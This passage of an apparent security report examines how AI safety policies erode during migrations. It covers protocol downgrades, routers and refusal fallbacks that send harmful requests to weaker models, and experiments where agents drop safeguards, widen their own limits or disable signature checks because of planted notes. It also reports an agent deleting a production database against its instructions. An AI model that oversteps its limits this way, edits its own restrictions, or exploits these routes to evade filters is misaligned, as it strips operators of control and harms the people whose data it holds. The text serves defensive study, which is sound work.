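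Each interface on a 1.0 agent card has its own protocol version, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. An attacker who can edit the card could delete the 1.0 interface and leave the 0.3 one, and a client that supports both would then use the older version. Version 1.0 also defines a way to sign cards, which lets a client detect the edit.

Signing is optional, however. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* summarises the rule this way: publishers may sign their cards, and clients should verify any signature they find. An attacker can therefore delete the signature along with the interface, as in STARTTLS stripping, unless the client already knows that the agent signs its cards and refuses an unsigned one.

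An attacker could also present an old signed card, such as one a company published before it adopted version 1.0, and the signature would still be valid. The client needs a way to recognise replaced cards, such as an expiry date or a record of the newest card it has seen. This attack is an inference from how signatures work, and no published demonstration of it against A2A is known.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1.0 specification and found eleven flaws, none of them a version downgrade, that remain even when everyone follows every rule and uses every optional safeguard. One concerns which signing keys clients trust. If a client accepts a key from an address on the card, an attacker can sign a false card and supply the matching key. For a related flaw, *A2ABreak* proposes that clients take keys only from sources the operator has configured. It also notes that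 a signature proves who published a card but not that the agent can do what the card advertises.

### Making a downgrade visible

AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces. Its draft *Versioning and Compatibility* instead has the interface state its version when it starts a task and the agent state its own when it begins the reply. The agent must not simply repeat the version it received. Each side can then compare the two versions and see immediately whether the other is running older software.

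The AG-UI draft also limits what a program may do for an older partner. The program may silently drop details the partner couldn't use, but if it drops meaningful content, it must warn the developer what was lost. If it doesn't know its partner's version, it must treat the partner as current. A2A assumes the older version when the header is missing, and an MCP client assumes an old server when it can't recognise the reply, so AG-UI's default is the least useful of the three to an attacker who can delete a version number.

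AG-UI's rules are still a draft, and nobody has measured how well they expose an attack. Under these rules, a program that finds its partner is using an older version will usually continue rather than refuse, and the warning goes to a developer who may not see it. The draft also does not authenticate the two statements. A proxy that translates between versions declares the version it sends, so a user interface behind one may never be told which version the original agent used.

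Some MCP and A2A software offers similar visibility. MCP's TypeScript and Python clients can report which version or era a connection uses, and ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, an A2A server library, includes the negotiated version in its response. An agent could check that value against a list of servers known to have migrated and stop if a listed server appears to have reverted. A dual-era MCP server can also check whether a client sends a legacy handshake after the server has successfully answered its modern probe, which may mean that something interfered with the answer.

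### Choosing between fallback, a pin and separate endpoints

Automatic fallback suits servers whose age the operator can't know, such as a supplier's product catalogue that the office agent occasionally consults. It is reasonable if the agent's important safeguards don't depend on the era, for example because the agent's own software checks each tool call before sending it. The operator should record the era of every connection and let remembered legacy answers expire quickly.

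A pin is better once the operator knows that the server is modern. The company that runs the office agent also owns its mail server, so it can upgrade the server, pin the agent to the July revision and set the server to reject legacy traffic. It needs both settings because the pin protects the agent from a forced fallback and the rejection stops other callers from choosing the old rules. In Python, the developer can connect once in automatic mode, confirm that the negotiated version is modern and save the server's reply for later pinned connections. The company also has to change its TypeScript clients from their default before the server starts rejecting legacy traffic, or it will lock out its own agents.

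Separate endpoints make sense when a server must still support some old clients. MCP's TypeScript library includes a function that identifies legacy requests, so a server can send them to one handler and everything else to a strict modern one. A malformed modern request goes to the strict handler and gets an error, so a simple mistake doesn't trigger a fallback.

Splitting the handlers achieves little if both offer the same tools and accept the same credentials, since a caller can still choose the old one. If the company's calendar client can't be upgraded yet, the legacy endpoint should offer calendar tools only, with credentials that don't work for mail or files. An attacker who reaches the old rules can then misuse the calendar but can't send the payroll file.

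## Routing requests between old and new models

An old model can still answer some of a company's requests after the company has converted its policy files and pinned its protocols. Part of a safety policy exists only in a model's training or in filters the developer attaches to that model, so the model a request is routed to determines some of the rules that apply to it.

Vendor documentation describes the routes to older models in detail. Two research groups have measured where model routers send harmful requests, but neither studied a policy migration, so applying their results to one is an inference.

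### Why a model version is also a policy version

A new behaviour specification doesn't change the models already in service. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI says the August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, the technique of working through a problem before answering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another revision on October 29, which reorganised the Spec around five values and adjusted some default behaviours.

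The Spec applies to OpenAI's models in general, but a model released in September 2026 may reflect none of October's changes. Anyone still running a pre-reasoning model has to look in an older edition for the guidance meant for it.

The same is true of Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its general-access Claude models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5, a later model, to follow values in a constitution, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

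Two products can also share their training and still have different policies. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that stop it from answering requests about subjects such as cyberattacks. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5. An operator's list of routes should therefore record each model's filters as well as its name.

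### How much safeguards differ between generations

On its alignment blog, OpenAI published the share of responses that complied with the Model Spec for several of its models:

| Model | Overall compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI sampled each model 20 times on every prompt, and a grader model scored each response five times, according to the *model spec evals* documentation. Newer models mostly did better, but GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking. The difference is small, but it shows that newer models are not always at least as compliant as older ones.

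The rates cover honesty and quality of work as well as safety, so you can't tell from them which prohibitions a model breaks. OpenAI expected newer models to score somewhat better simply because the Spec had changed since it trained the older ones, which may have followed their own editions better than these scores suggest. An operator estimating exposure can ignore the reason for a model's score, because an attacker who reaches GPT-4o gets the same behaviour either way.

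Anthropic reports that one of its external partners found Fable 5 had the most robust safeguards against harmful cyber requests of any model it tested, including the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message requests, even when they used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards). Routing requests to the even older Opus 4.6 can remove a layer of protection, since that model has no safeguards that block cyber requests.

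A model's age may matter less than who made it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, sent 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, to three models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and an older GPT-4 version to 14%. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from another company, gave harmful answers to 76%. All three models are now old, but operators who choose a backup from a different supplier, so that one outage can't stop both, may likewise get a model that answers many more harmful prompts.

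Some newer models are more permissive on purpose. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer high-risk requests that have both defensive and offensive uses, and offers it only through a vetted programme, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. A policy engine that ranked models by release date would rank it above GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI built it from.

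### Pinned names, aliases and fallback chains

Developers often write an exact model name into their software because they have tested that model and want its behaviour to stay the same. Pinning an old model this way also keeps the old rules in place. If each request includes the model name as a field, anyone who can edit that field can choose the model.

An alias is a name that the provider can point at different models over time, which saves developers from updating their code. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the caller. A security team testing from its own approved project may therefore reach a different model from the one that answers the company's agent.

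Default choices can work like aliases. Until June 2026, a Claude Code user could choose "Default" to reach a model that an administrator had disallowed, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), an unofficial guide. Version 2.1.175 added the `enforceAvailableModels` setting, which applies the restriction to the default too.

Claude Code can switch to a backup model without the user choosing to. Anthropic's *v2.1.166* release notes list a new setting for up to three backup models. The example in Classmethod's *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.166–v2.1.168* (2026) starts with Opus 4.8, falls back to Opus 4.7 and ends with Sonnet 4.6. An operator who copied it would need to check which safeguards each of the three has, because a long outage could send all the company's work to the last one.

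The same release made Claude Code retry a turn once on the fallback model after an unexpected error that it would otherwise have reported. Anthropic excluded authentication, rate-limit, request-size and connection errors from this retry. The exclusions help with security as well as debugging, since an outsider can often cause these errors, for example by using up a shared quota or sending an oversized file.

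### What routers do with harmful requests

A router is a program that chooses a model for each request, usually to save money. In the common two-model design, it estimates the probability that the stronger, more expensive model $M_s$ would give a better answer to the request $q$ than the weaker model $M_w$. It then compares that estimate with a threshold $\alpha$ set by the operator:

$$R(q) = \begin{cases} M_s & \text{if } P(M_s \text{ wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ M_w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

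This rule doesn't consider whether the request is dangerous. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested how five routers handled harmful prompts. Three were open-source routers trained on people's preferences between models' answers, and two were commercial ones in Amazon's Bedrock service.

| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open source) | 96% |
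| BERT classifier (open source) | 92% |
| Causal language model (open source) | 52% |
| Bedrock router for Anthropic models | 90% |
| Bedrock router for Meta models | 31% |

The paper's abstract singles out the BERT router for sending jailbreak attempts to weaker models, but the matrix-factorisation router and Bedrock's Anthropic router did much the same. These results are for plain harmful requests, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate anything.

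How much this matters depends on the weaker model. In the matrix-factorisation tests, the weaker model was Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful prompt. GPT-4o, the stronger model, refused all the plain prompts but complied with 60% of those that used persuasion techniques. The paper doesn't report these rates for the Bedrock pairs. Claude 3 Haiku, the weaker model in the Anthropic pair, may have refused many of the prompts it received.

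Kassem and colleagues looked for the cause in the routers' training data. Of 48 harmful prompts that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data, and they considered this a possible backdoor, a weakness introduced through training. Another explanation is that people comparing two answers tend to prefer an answer to a refusal. A router trained on their choices would then learn to rate the stricter model lower on harmful requests. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if it is right, training a router on more preferences of the same kind wouldn't help.

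The wording of a request can also change its route. Adding words about mathematics or programming to requests on other subjects switched them to the stronger model 98% of the time on average. This wastes money but doesn't weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues measured attacks that send requests to the weaker model instead. They tested four open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, with the threshold set so that half of the harmful prompts would normally go to each. They then added text to the start of prompts to lower the router's estimate. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

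| Router | No attack | Attacker can see the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity ranking | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Causal language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the matrix-factorisation results. The attack with access to scores sent 96.2% of prompts to Mixtral. Using the two models' own failure rates, the expected result is

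$$0.962 \times 76\% + 0.038 \times 10.4\% = 73.5\%,$$

almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues measured. The added text didn't make either model noticeably easier to jailbreak. It only changed which model received the prompt, so an attacker who could select Mixtral directly would do slightly better, at 76%, with no attack on the router.

The attack sometimes failed. When the attacker could see the causal language model router's scores, the attack slightly reduced the number of harmful answers, because the added text made prompts look more complex and the router sent more of them to GPT-4o. The last column probably overstates what an outsider could do, because Zhang and colleagues used the same four routers they were testing to help choose sample questions for that attack.

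The paper's defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a filter that runs before the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones, judging each time whether the two belong to the same category, and blocks the request if most comparisons mark it as an attack. It was trained on pairs of requests, including ordinary requests paired with manipulated versions of themselves. The filter takes about 0.009 seconds and identified almost all of the manipulated requests in the paper's tests. When attackers knew the filter's internal workings and designed their text to evade it, 26% to 32% of attacks still succeeded.

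Those tests used ordinary questions that an attacker was trying to push towards the expensive model, so they don't show how well the filter catches harmful requests aimed at the weaker model. The filter also can't catch Kassem and colleagues' plain harmful prompts, because they contain no manipulation to detect. Having several routers vote gave almost no protection, because text that misdirected one usually misdirected the others.

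According to SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*, the security vendor Adversa AI claimed in 2025 that certain wording in a prompt could make GPT-5's router send the prompt to an older model, where old jailbreaks worked again.

### Retrying after a refusal

A gateway can also send a request to another model when the first model's filter refuses it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this feature of the company's API. When a classifier declines a request, the API can run the same request on a model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal, or on up to three models that the customer lists. Refusals trigger this fallback but overloads and server errors don't, which is the reverse of how Claude Code's outage chain works.

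Several restrictions limit this route. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, customers can list only fallback models that Anthropic permits for the refusing model, which for Fable 5 are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Some refusal categories have no recommended fallback model, and in automatic mode those refusals stand. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those in the biology category, to discourage large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards.

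The restrictions are looser when customers write their own retry logic. Anthropic tells such customers in its documentation to detect the refusal and send the same request to another model. For these retries, the permitted list determines whether the customer gets a billing credit, and AWS describes the same condition for Fable 5 on Bedrock. A company's own gateway could presumably forgo the credit and send the request to any model, including another supplier's. If the gateway tries each model on a list until one answers, an attacker can reach the most permissive model on that list.

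A gateway can also do this by mistake. Anthropic's API reports a refusal as a successful response with a reason attached, so software that retries only after errors won't retry it. But OpenAI's API returns an error with the code `cyber_policy` when it blocks a suspicious request, so a gateway that treats every error as an outage would pass the blocked request to its backup model. A gateway can avoid this by listing the errors that permit a fallback and returning everything else to the caller.

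For about an hour after a refusal triggers a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later turns of that conversation straight to the model that answered. Because the trigger is the content of the conversation, someone who never sends a request might be able to cause the switch. For example, if the office agent reads a document full of material that resembles malware research, the rest of the conversation could move to an older model. This is an inference from the documented behaviour, and nobody appears to have tested it.

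Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, and a special block marks a switch from one model to another. Later turns that go directly to the fallback model don't contain that block, so a monitor that searches only for the block would miss them. It should compare the model named in every response with the one the agent requested. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that people evaluating Fable 5 had to search the logs to learn which answers came from Opus 4.8.

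### Settings that change with the model

The same settings may have different effects on different models. OpenAI's API accepts developer messages, which carry the application's own instructions, only for newer models. Suppose the office agent puts its email rule in a developer message and then falls back to an older model. The request might fail, which is safe. Or a compatibility shim might convert the rule into an ordinary user message, and the older model might give it no more weight than a request from the person the rule is supposed to restrict.

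Filter thresholds also vary between models. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category of request, based on what the model can do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. That could mean fewer false alarms, a looser threshold or both, so refusal counts are a poor way to compare the two models' policies. OpenAI similarly applies extra automated safeguards in its API only to models it classifies as a high or critical cybersecurity risk.

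A fallback can change a request's reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a mode that allows reasoning only between tool calls. Sonnet 5 doesn't support this mode, so when a request that uses it falls back to Sonnet 5, the API turns reasoning off for that attempt. OpenAI found that its Thinking models generally followed the Model Spec better than Instant models released around the same time, but an operator would have to test whether turning reasoning off makes Sonnet 5 less compliant.

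Anthropic's API handles most other mismatches more strictly. It rejects a request at the outset if any model on the customer's list doesn't support a feature the request uses. A company's own gateway could be equally strict about its safety settings, allowing only models that accept all of them into the chain.

### When the weaker model is the safer one

Some developers deliberately send dangerous requests to a weaker model. When a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities is flagged, Fable 5 hands it to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this is because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, redirected suspicious cyber requests to GPT-5.2 and could redirect all of an account's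 requests after repeated flags.

OpenAI later let users choose whether to switch models. When a request to some GPT-5.6 models needs an extra safety check, the user may be able to retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model that doesn't use that check. OpenAI says that its other safeguards still apply and that this control never switches models without telling the user.

These arrangements make sense only if capability and strictness are separate properties:

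| | Refuses more | Refuses less |
|---|---|---|
| More capable | Fable 5 with its classifiers: misuse is difficult, but serious if it succeeds | GPT-5.6-Cyber: safety depends on vetting the users |
| Less capable | Llama 2, which passed a single-try test of 50 harmful requests: little danger, but limited use | Mistral-7B: easy to misuse, but only for tasks within its ability |

Routing a request from Fable 5 to a weaker model that also refuses less can reduce harm if the harmful task is difficult. An older model may lack the skill to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, for example. For easy tasks, the older model is the greater risk, because any model that can operate the office agent's mail tool can send the payroll file to a stranger, and one with looser training is less likely to refuse. Most permission rules cover easy actions like this.

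With deliberate fallback, users will also tolerate a stricter filter, because a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. Vaughan describes dozens of reports of Codex's filter flagging legitimate work. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would catch harmless requests, and it reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. For someone who can already use Opus 4.8 directly, the fallback adds nothing to the effective policy, but at a company that has forbidden Opus 4.8, it adds a route to that model.

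There is less published evidence for the combined system than for its parts. Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but in those tests Fable 5 blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The tests also included no attempts to evade the safeguards.

When a classifier interrupts a streamed response (one sent as the model writes it), the fallback model receives the text that the stronger model has already produced and continues from there. The weaker model might then complete something it couldn't have started. If the response isn't streamed, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again, which is safer for a request that a filter has judged dangerous.

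### Keeping or retiring old models

Retiring a model everywhere closes every route to it at once, including routes nobody listed. In May 2026 OpenAI continued to retire little-used older models from ChatGPT, including o3 and GPT-4.5. But a retirement may cover only one product, so a company should check whether its own software can still reach the model another way.

Users have good reasons to object when a model is replaced. A company may have spent months testing a model for one job, and a replacement can change results that customers or regulators rely on. The replacement may also lack features that the old model had. When OpenAI removed canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from its GPT-5.5 models, it let paying users continue using canvas through older models for a limited time, which gave them a reason to stay on those models.

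Old models also keep services running. When Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers with a backup could carry on, while those who relied on Fable 5 alone had to stop or find a workaround. Fable 5's safeguards also depend on an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the classifiers catch.

Retiring the old model doesn't guarantee stricter behaviour either. Its replacement may refuse fewer of the requests an operator wants blocked, as the lower score for GPT-5.4 Thinking suggests. The operator should test both models with its own prohibited requests before switching.

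The risk from an old model depends mostly on how requests reach it and what the model can do. Operators can reasonably start by removing it from routers, defaults and fallback chains, where an attacker might reach it without anybody choosing it. Applications that still need the model can then call it by its exact name, with an end date and only the tools the job requires. A model that summarises old contracts for one team and can't send email would do little harm if it stayed in service for another six months. But if the same model is the last backup for an agent with access to payroll, operators should remove it immediately, even if the agent then sometimes stops during an outage.

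### Enforcing rules outside the model

An operator can use software outside the model to enforce rules about actions, instead of relying on each model's training. The office agent's mail tool can refuse to send to any address outside the company's domain, whichever model asked it to send the message. OpenAI recommends this kind of control for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It advises customers to check each proposed tool call against an approved scope, deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous ones for a person to review, and block actions when the review is unavailable. OpenAI treats this control as separate from its own API safeguards, so the customer has to build it.

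The benefit for fallback chains is easy to state. Let $A(m)$ be the actions that model $m$ might attempt and $C$ the actions that the external check permits. If $M$ is the set of models an attacker can reach, the actions that get through are

$$C \cap \bigcup_{m \in M} A(m) \subseteq C.$$

Adding a badly behaved model to the chain can enlarge the union, but nothing outside $C$ gets through. For this to hold, the rule has to be in the tool or in a gateway that every tool call passes through. If the older model has its own connection to the mail server, perhaps left over from an earlier version of the agent, its messages bypass the check.

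Repeating the rule in the prompt is a weaker substitute. Each fallback model receives the rule along with the request, but the last model in the chain may follow it less reliably than the newest one does.

External checks work best for rules that a program can evaluate, such as who may receive a file. They are much less reliable for judging whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous or an email is manipulative. For these judgments, the operator can run the same content filter on the output of every model, including fallbacks. The filter will still make mistakes, possibly more on a model whose style it wasn't trained to judge. The operator should therefore also choose fallback models that refuse harmful requests themselves, and leave some requests unanswered when no available model is strict enough.

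## Agents that choose a weaker path themselves

A fallback chain or a client library's retry rule follows an order that somebody wrote in advance, so an engineer can read it and list every path it can take. When a step fails, an agent reads the error and decides what to try next, which may be the same tool, a different tool or a sequence of steps that nobody planned. The office agent, for instance, might switch to an older mail tool that still applies version 1. An agent that can write to configuration files may also change the rules themselves.

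The software company PocketOS lost its production database to a failure of this kind in 2026, according to its chief executive. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found mismatched credentials during a routine task. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated part of the company's data. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) adds that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless explicitly requested.

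That incident involved neither an attacker nor a policy migration. The other evidence comes from experiments, none of which involved replacing an AI safety policy, so applying their results to a migration is an inference.

### Safeguards that disappear after a failure

Ma and colleagues tested agents on twelve kinds of task that required them to scan a file before uploading it, back up a file before changing it, or validate their access before querying a database. Written procedures described these safeguards, but the tools didn't enforce them. In 756 runs, seven models attempted the tasks with no faults, with random faults, or with faults aimed at the safeguard. The researchers judged each run by the files, uploads and queries it produced and ignored the agent's own account.

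| | No faults | Random faults | Faults in the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Lost protection after a fault | Not applicable | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |
| Lacked protection for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still finished the task. An operator who checked only whether the report had arrived would have counted those runs as successes.

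The models differed widely. Faults in the safeguard raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its runs. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the safeguards from the start in 25 of 36 runs and never finished a task with them in place, so the fact that it never dropped a protection after a fault is misleading.

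A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, tested whether better information about the failure would help agents keep their protections. The wording of the error made little difference. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143 runs when the tool reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown one. Signed evidence of the safeguard's status helped DeepSeek Flash, reducing its losses after "unknown" results from 6 of 36 runs to none, but it didn't help GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, an agent received authentic confirmation that a protection was missing and continued anyway.

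DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a protection more often when outages lasted longer. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the safeguard could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. An attacker who can prolong an outage may therefore gain more from some models than from others.

### Newer models and more powerful tools

Five of the seven models belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, so the rates may overstate the risk from current models. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into tasks on a private copy of GitLab, a platform for managing code. To succeed, an agent had to produce the right result and carry out the required reads and verification. GPT-4o mini needed help to recover from errors, whereas the newer Sol and Claude models completed the recoverable cases without it.

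Other experiments found the same reaction to failure in a wider range of models, though its frequency varied greatly between them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. All six could do the job, but three had more power than the task required, such as direct access to a whole database. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors. Six of eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often as errors accumulated, doing so immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

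In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of tasks when nothing failed. When the ordinary tools failed on the first try, it switched to a powerful tool in 57% of tasks before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This was safe, but the model completed only a fifth of the tasks, even though a second try would have worked.

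The researchers also told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and labelled each tool with its privilege level. Together, these measures raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 19% to 51%. That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but the agent still used a more powerful tool than it needed in many tasks.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not stop it from using excessive privileges. Yang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model before and after such training. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%. The second test measured a different behaviour, since none of its tasks was harmful in itself.

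An agent may also weaken a tool it already has. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) lists unsafe ways that agents react to errors, including switching off certificate checks, falling back from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP and loosening access permissions.

### ARGUS: keeping the requirement when the plan changes

Ma and colleagues propose a defence called ARGUS, which lets an agent change its plan but keeps the original requirements in force. It has three parts:

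1. The Security Obligation Manager records which conditions an action must meet and whether valid evidence shows that it meets them. The operator defines the conditions, so a failed tool can't remove them. A scan counts only for the exact contents and destination of the file it covered, so editing the file makes the scan invalid.
2. The Recovery Plan Validator tries the agent's new plan on copies of the files and records. It accepts a plan that copies a file and then edits it, but rejects one that edits the file first, even though both produce a backup.
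3. The Effect Enforcement Controller repeats the checks immediately before each real action, because a file or permission may have changed since the plan passed. It applies the same checks to ordinary tool calls that aren't part of a plan.

Let $P$ be the operator's policy, $a$ the proposed action, $s$ the current state and $E$ the evidence collected so far. If $O(P,a,s)$ is the set of conditions that apply, the unmet conditions are

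$$U = \{o \in O(P,a,s) \mid \neg \mathit{Valid}(o,E,s)\}.$$

The controller permits the action only if $U$ is empty. Switching upload tools doesn't change the conditions, because they depend on the upload and not on the steps that led to it.

The researchers tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models. They compared no enforcement with two kinds of enforcement, one that only blocked unsafe actions and one that also guided the agent towards a safe alternative. All 97 violations occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it. A gate that covers every action should produce this result, so the test mostly confirms that the software worked as designed in the test environment.

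Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks when the safeguards failed and nothing enforced them, but only 7 when the protection was intact. DeepSeek Flash safely finished 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone and all 35 of its completed runs with guidance. The plan validator probably contributed little to this, since it accepted only 23 plans in the experiment, of which the agents carried out 21. Most of the benefit seems to have come from blocking unsafe actions and giving the agent useful advice.

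However, recovery advice doesn't always help. In Gupta's main comparison, it changed the success rate by between −8.3 and +1.1 percentage points, depending on the group of runs. An operator should therefore test the advice separately from the gate.

ARGUS's last test came closest to a policy migration. It used scripts instead of agents and changed the user's authority after a plan was approved but before its final step. In 16 cases, the change was a new policy. The original version of ARGUS let all 112 outdated operations proceed, including those 16, while a version that rechecked the current authority before each action rejected them all. A company that adopts such a system would need the version that rechecks, or an approval granted under the old policy could still take effect after the new one arrived.

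The guarantee covers only the actions the operator has connected to ARGUS. It also holds only if nothing changes between the final check and the action, which is harder to ensure across several machines.

### Agents that remove the protection from a file

In Han's experiment with the planted compatibility note, the agents maintained the configuration of an SSH server that offered both quantum-resistant and older encryption. The table gives the number of runs, for each model and defence, in which the agent removed the quantum-resistant option and left a valid configuration.

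| Model and defence | With the note | With a neutral document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no defence | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, attack detector | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.1, policy prompt | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack detector | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no defence | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The detector, which looks for text meant to take control of a model, gave the note a score of almost zero. GPT-5.1 refused the request when it was written as an obvious attack but complied when it resembled normal advice, whether in a document or in a tool's own description. The result also held in a separate OpenAI agent framework, where GPT-5.1 removed the protection in 39 of 40 runs.

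The policy prompt, an instruction to preserve the protection, stopped the attack without blocking legitimate edits to the same setting. In a different test, the prompt listed five prohibited methods. The agent used none of them in 200 runs, but in 23 of 40 other runs it made a harmful change to the lifetime of encryption keys, which the list didn't mention.

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) found a similar gap without any attacker. The agents in the study had a tool for changing their own configuration, including limits on where they could write files and who could contact them. Users made ordinary requests, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same network. Some requests named the setting to change, while others described only the goal. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a change to a protected setting.

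| Protection | Request described a goal | Request named the setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the protected settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check inside the configuration tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt stopped requests that used its own vocabulary but had no clear effect on the others. The check inside the tool didn't depend on wording because it examined the setting the agent was about to change. In 167 cases across GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Llama model, the check let no protected changes through, though the agents attempted one in 65 of those cases. Without those attempts, the result would be weak evidence that the check works. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also widened their own limits when nothing stopped them.

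Hossain and Mahmud used only six wordings for each type of request, so their percentages are rough. Their check also protects only one tool, and an agent that can run shell commands can rewrite the configuration file directly.

These results matter to a company that asks an agent to convert its policy files. The agent may remove a prohibition without being asked if that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. Working near a security setting may also increase the risk. Han found that agents lost quantum-resistant encryption in 46 of 360 runs when a neutral request involved editing the file that contained the setting, compared with 5 of 180 runs when the requested work was elsewhere. Han suggests that closeness to the setting explains the difference, but no experiment isolated that cause.

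### A model that resisted one task and failed another

Claude Sonnet 5's resistance in the encryption test didn't extend to a second task. Han gave agents a script that downloaded a software release, verified its digital signature and installed it. The requested edit was harmless and unrelated to signatures, but a planted note gave a reason to stop relying on the signature check. Han then ran each edited script with genuine and tampered releases. A run counted as a failure only if the script still installed the genuine releases and also installed a tampered one.

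Claude Sonnet 5 failed in all 20 runs. Its reports acknowledged the security consequence in 18 of them, so it usually made the change despite recognising the problem. GPT-5.1 also failed in all 20 runs with the same note, but it failed in none of the 20 runs with a neutral note and none of the 20 in which the script had a real reliability problem.

The reason given in the note affected how GPT-5.1 disabled the check. When the note described the check as unreliable, the agent left the verification command in the script but ignored its result, but when the note described the check as unnecessary, the agent deleted the command in 19 of 20 runs. A reviewer who searched the script for the command would have caught only the deletions.

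Operators can't infer from one refusal that a model will protect other safeguards. The sample is small, though, and Han built the repository and chose the notes after seeing similar ones work. Han also looked for the behaviour in public code, where agents had edited 9,659 files for building or releasing software. Of these files, 23 mentioned a signature check, and none of the edits to them removed or disabled one. The experiments show that agents can do this, but not how often it happens in practice.

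### Declared and delivered protection

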